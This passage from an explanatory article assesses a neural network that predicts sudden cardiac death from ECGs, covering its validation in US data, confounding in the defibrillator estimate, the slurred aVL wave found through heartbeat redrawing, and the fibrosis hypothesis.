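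Their other explanation is that US hospitals receive higher payments when they record these arrhythmias, so they probably look for them more often. The researchers add that the network would appear more accurate if US doctors monitored high-risk patients more closely than others. A doctor who sees an abnormal ECG and orders a heart monitor makes it more likely that the predicted arrhythmia is recorded, much as doctors' suspicions influenced the outcome for the sepsis model. This problem affects the Swedish data less, because a death is recorded whether or not anyone was monitoring the heart. The two datasets therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

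The US data also show that the score is hard to use in a new place. At first the researchers flagged the riskiest 1.8% in each country. A second referee pointed out that a hospital can't do this until it knows how risk is distributed among its patients. The team then applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, everywhere. This flagged 22.6% of the US ECGs, and 10.9% of those were followed by a ventricular arrhythmia. No health system could offer defibrillators to a fifth of the people who have an ECG, so a US hospital would need a different cut-off.

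For the score, the lockbox and foreign data together strongly support the first of the four claims, that the pattern holds in new patients. However, the team that built the network ran all the tests. Outside researchers can't repeat them because the team has not released the network's settings, which disappointed the second referee. Obermeyer and colleagues said they would prefer to release the settings but were unsure how European privacy law would apply.

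### Deaths from other causes

A network that detected only general ill health would predict every kind of death. As a negative control, the team therefore checked whether the score also predicted cardiac arrests not caused by a disturbed rhythm. Against the same kind of controls, the AUC was 0.585 for these arrests and 0.769 for arrhythmic arrests (both figures from the submitted paper).

Obermeyer and colleagues describe 0.585 as approaching random guessing, but its interval runs from 0.545 to 0.662, so the score contains some information about general illness. Most of its accuracy seems to come from something more specific to the heart's rhythm, partly because the training included distinguishing sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths.

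This control makes general frailty an unlikely explanation, but it does little to rule out heart disease that doctors already know how to diagnose. An old heart attack, for example, leaves traces on the ECG and makes fatal arrhythmias more likely, so it would produce the same pair of AUCs.

The second referee noticed a possible sign of the opposite problem in Sweden. Among the patients with the highest scores, recorded arrhythmias made up a smaller share of all arrhythmias and sudden deaths than among other patients. The referee asked whether the network was picking out people whose deaths a defibrillator could not prevent. The researchers suggested that the highest-risk patients more often die before anyone records the arrhythmia. In a simulation, they showed that a drop in recording of about 10% among the riskiest tenth of patients would be enough to produce the pattern. This shows only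 that their explanation is possible, and the revised paper mentions both explanations.

### Patients who already had a defibrillator

To find out whether defibrillators help the patients whom the network flags, the team looked at people who already had one. A direct comparison between patients with and without the device would be misleading because doctors choose who gets it. The researchers used a regression that tries to allow for this, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works:

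| Deaths within a year | No defibrillator | Defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Flagged | 8% | 5% |

Among patients who were not flagged, the death rate is 2 percentage points higher for those with a defibrillator, presumably because doctors chose sicker patients for the device. If doctors chose flagged patients in the same way, and the device gave them no extra benefit, 8 + 2 = 10% of those with a defibrillator would die. Only 5% do, so the estimated reduction in deaths is 50%.

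The submitted paper estimated that high-risk patients with defibrillators had 60.3% fewer deaths from any cause than expected. The published figure is 54.4%, but Dockrill and Patient Care both report it as a figure for sudden cardiac death. Since the two figures appear to concern different outcomes, the lower one doesn't show that the estimate shrank.

The method assumes that doctors select patients for defibrillators in the same way in the flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose that defibrillators do nothing, and that a quarter of the flagged patients have an advanced illness such as cancer. If 20% of these patients and 4% of the other flagged patients die within the year, the death rate for all flagged patients is 8%. Doctors rarely implant a defibrillator in someone who is dying of another disease. If they choose only among the other flagged patients, and again pick those whose risk is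 2 percentage points higher, 6% of the flagged patients with a defibrillator die. The method still predicts 10%, so it would wrongly estimate that defibrillators prevent 40% of deaths.

Selection clearly affected the real numbers. The second referee found it odd that the submitted regression seemed to link defibrillators with more sudden cardiac deaths but fewer deaths overall. Obermeyer and colleagues replied that doctors give defibrillators to people they expect to die suddenly, so these figures reflect doctors' choices and not the device's effect. To support the method, they applied it to patients with a low ejection fraction and got a result close to that of randomised trials.

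The check is less reassuring now than when they wrote that reply. According to *Plötzlicher Herztod* (idw, 2026), a press release about the European research project PROFID, the main trials are more than twenty years old and predate many of today's drugs. The project compared deaths with and without defibrillators among 32,214 people who had a low ejection fraction after a heart attack. The survival advantage of defibrillators shrank over the years, and the researchers could no longer detect it in the data from 2015 to 2020. The Swedish ECGs date from 2012 to 2016. If defibrillators had become less useful by then, a method that reproduces the old trials may overestimate their benefit. PROFID's comparison isn't randomised either, so it could be wrong for similar reasons, and a trial is now due to settle the question.

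Two other ECG markers identified people at high risk but did not help doctors choose whom to treat. One reflects how the heartbeat adjusts after an extra beat, and the other reflects how much one part of the tracing varies from beat to beat. The American College of Cardiology's *REFINE-ICD* (2025) reports that heart attack survivors with both markers were 2.59 times as likely to die. The researchers randomised 597 such patients, with ejection fractions of 36–50%, to a defibrillator or to drugs alone. Over about six years, 24.5% of the defibrillator group died, compared with 21.3% of the drugs-only group. Nearly half of the deaths had nothing to do with the heart.

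Obermeyer's patients might do better with defibrillators because their risk is more specifically of sudden death. Only 3.8% of the REFINE-ICD patients without a defibrillator died suddenly in about six years, or roughly 0.6% a year. In Sweden, the rate within one year of a flagged ECG was 7.0%, more than ten times as high. That rate is per ECG, but a rate per person would probably still be several times as high. A defibrillator can prevent more deaths when more of them are sudden. Still, the direct evidence for the fourth claim, that people can act on a pattern to change the outcome, is one observational estimate that could be seriously confounded. That is enough to justify a trial, and the researchers say randomised trials are needed.

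### Redrawing a heartbeat until it looks dangerous

To find out what the network relied on, the researchers used a version of the procedure that Ludwig and Mullainathan had applied to police photographs. They built a second model that generates realistic heartbeats. The podcast Code & Cure describes it as a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the heartbeat from the list. Small changes to the list produce slightly different heartbeats that still look real. The researchers started with a low-risk patient's ECG and changed it step by step in the direction that raised the risk score.

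Many of the changes were ones cardiologists already associate with risk, such as axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the electrical signal. An unfamiliar one appeared in lead aVL. The R wave normally falls steeply after its peak, but in the high-risk versions the last part of the fall was slower, or slurred. One referee described this as a missing S wave. Scientific American reports that nobody had described the change in the medical literature before.

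This method could also produce a slurred wave by mistake, because variational autoencoders tend to blur fine detail. If the model had seen few high-risk heartbeats, it might have drawn them too smoothly. To check, the researchers measured on real ECGs how fast the voltage changes during the QRS complex, which they call the first difference, and how fast that rate itself changes, the second difference. A slurred wave has a lower first difference. Both can be calculated from any ECG without the network.

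In real Swedish ECGs, a lower first difference in aVL was associated with more sudden deaths. The second referee noted that this sign tends to occur with axis deviation and with a block in one branch of the heart's wiring, both of which cardiologists already recognise, and asked how much it added. In a regression that included both, Obermeyer and colleagues found that each standard deviation of slower voltage change was associated with about 0.10 percentage points more sudden deaths a year, compared with an average of 0.52%. The figure for axis deviation was 0.08 points, so the new sign adds about as much as axis deviation does.

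The regression also adjusted for heart rate and for the length of several parts of the heartbeat. The team's list of adjustments does not include age, sex or earlier heart disease, any of which might slow the signal and also make sudden death more likely. Flecainide, a drug doctors prescribe for some abnormal heart rhythms, also slows the signal's passage through the heart muscle, so a slurred wave could sometimes be an effect of treatment.

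The researchers also compared the sign with several known ones, such as a fragmented QRS complex, in which the spike has extra notches that would make the voltage change faster. They also checked for a delay between the start of the spike and its peak, but it was no longer than usual in the high-risk heartbeats. These comparisons make it fairly likely that the slurred wave had not been described before, but they don't show that it reveals a heart problem cardiologists could not have found in another way.

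### The same signal in other leads

The first referee found it surprising that one lead should matter so much, and asked how well the other leads would do on their own. The team calculated the two differences in each of the twelve leads, and then trained twelve new networks that each saw only one lead. The table shows a selection from the submitted data, in which 0.5% of all ECGs came before a sudden death within a year:

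| What the prediction uses | AUC | Sudden cardiac deaths within a year, riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First difference, aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference, aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| First difference, lead III | 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Second difference, lead V5 | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| Network with aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Network with V5 only | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| Network with all twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

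The measurements work about as well in most other leads as in aVL, although they are nearly useless in a few, such as V2 and V3. In the regressions, the first difference was significantly associated with sudden death in nine of the twelve leads, and the association was stronger in V5 and lead III than in aVL. The second difference was not significantly associated with sudden death in aVL, and in three other leads the association was in the opposite direction.

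Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that the result had challenged their prior belief. They had concentrated on aVL because the change there was the most visually striking, and it was again the most visible when they repeated the redrawing several times. But how visible a change is to a person depends on the shape of the wave in that lead, and a network can use a difference of a few hundredths of a millivolt as easily as a large one.

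The table also shows that the sign accounts for only about a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance. A network that saw only aVL had an AUC of 0.79, and the sign measured in the same lead had an AUC of 0.58. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance leaves 0.29 for the network and 0.08 for the sign, a little over a quarter as much, so even within that lead most of the useful information is something else. Compared with the network that used all twelve leads, the share is just under a quarter. People with the most slurred waves were about three times as likely as average to die suddenly, whereas those the full network flagged were nearly twelve times as likely.

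The researchers told the referee that the measurements are only a simple proxy for the shape they saw, and that they highlight the sign as a source of hypotheses about the heart, not for its predictive power. That is fair, but it means the network's impressive figures, such as the 7.0% rate of sudden death, don't apply to the wave that a cardiologist can see.

The single-lead results also matter for Obermeyer's hope of screening people with smartwatches. Scientific American reports that the network does only slightly worse on the lower-quality signals from consumer devices. But a watch usually records one lead, similar to lead I. Of the ECGs rated riskiest by the network given only lead I, 3.4% came before a sudden death, compared with 6.1% for the network given all twelve leads.

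### Scar tissue as a possible cause

The team proposes fibrosis, the spread of scar tissue through the heart muscle, as the explanation. Scar tissue conducts electricity poorly, so the signal breaks up and arrives late in some places. This could slur the end of the QRS complex. It could also cause an arrhythmia, because a signal that travels around scar tissue may re-enter muscle that has already recovered and set off another beat.

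Some of the high-risk patients had also had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart, which showed subtle, widespread fibrosis. Obermeyer and colleagues note that widespread fibrosis as an explanation fits the finding that most leads contain the signal, since a process that affects the whole heart should be visible from many directions. But ageing and many other heart diseases could also affect the whole heart, and the team reached this interpretation after seeing the result.

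Selection bias may also affect the MRI evidence. Doctors order a heart scan when they already suspect a problem, so fibrosis would be fairly common among scanned patients whatever their ECG showed. It would be more informative to compare people with and without slurred waves who were scanned for the same reason, with their scar tissue measured by someone who had not seen the ECGs. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because no one has confirmed it with biopsies. At the first referee's request, the team also emphasised in the paper that the explanation is speculative. The third claim, that the pattern comes from the disease, therefore has moderate support for the score, mainly from the negative control. The support for fibrosis as the cause of the slurred wave is weak.

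Even if biopsies confirmed fibrosis, doctors still wouldn't know whether to implant a defibrillator. The CMR GUIDE trial enrolled about 350 people who had scar tissue on an MRI scan and an ejection fraction of 36–50%, and randomised them to either a defibrillator or an implanted recorder that only monitors the heart. The American College of Cardiology's *CMR GUIDE* (2026) reports that almost as many patients died suddenly or had a serious arrhythmia with defibrillators (14) as with recorders (16).

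Defibrillators may have had a benefit that doesn't appear in the combined figure. Three patients with defibrillators died suddenly, compared with ten with recorders, while serious arrhythmias were more common with defibrillators (12 against 6). We would expect this pattern if defibrillators made some otherwise fatal arrhythmias survivable. But if they had no effect on sudden death, 13 deaths would still split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. Deaths from all causes were also similar in the two groups.

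### After publication

Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote a commentary on it. He told *Scientific American* that "we extracted new knowledge from an artificial intelligence model" and pointed out that cardiologists had studied ECGs for more than a century. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and was not involved in the study, said that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

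The two are discussing different claims, and both seem right, though Lai's "new knowledge" should for now mean a new sign, not a new cause of death. Obermeyer's advice is close to Chugh's. He wouldn't recommend a defibrillator to anyone because of the score, but he thinks doctors could use it to decide who needs further tests. That would be the triage route to action, as with C-reactive protein. Nobody has yet shown that patients live longer when doctors use the score this way.

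The team has started work in that direction. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that clinicians will contact people with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. (It also lists the tests in the United States and Taiwan as part of this phase, but the published paper already includes them.) The patches could help with the problem in the US data, because they would record arrhythmias whether or not a doctor was worried, but only if some people with low scores wore them too.

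Other groups are finding that ECGs help to predict cardiac arrest. UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (2026) describes University of Washington models that use ECGs and health records to identify people at high risk in the general population. This work makes it more plausible that a routine ECG contains information about cardiac-arrest risk, but it does not test the slurred wave.

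By early December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a test of the wave, and no trial seems to have randomised patients based on the score. Testing the wave would be fairly easy, even though the network's settings are not public. Any group with digital ECGs and records of later deaths can calculate the two differences and adjust them for age, sex, known heart disease and drugs. The Taiwanese data that Obermeyer and colleagues used are open to non-profit researchers.
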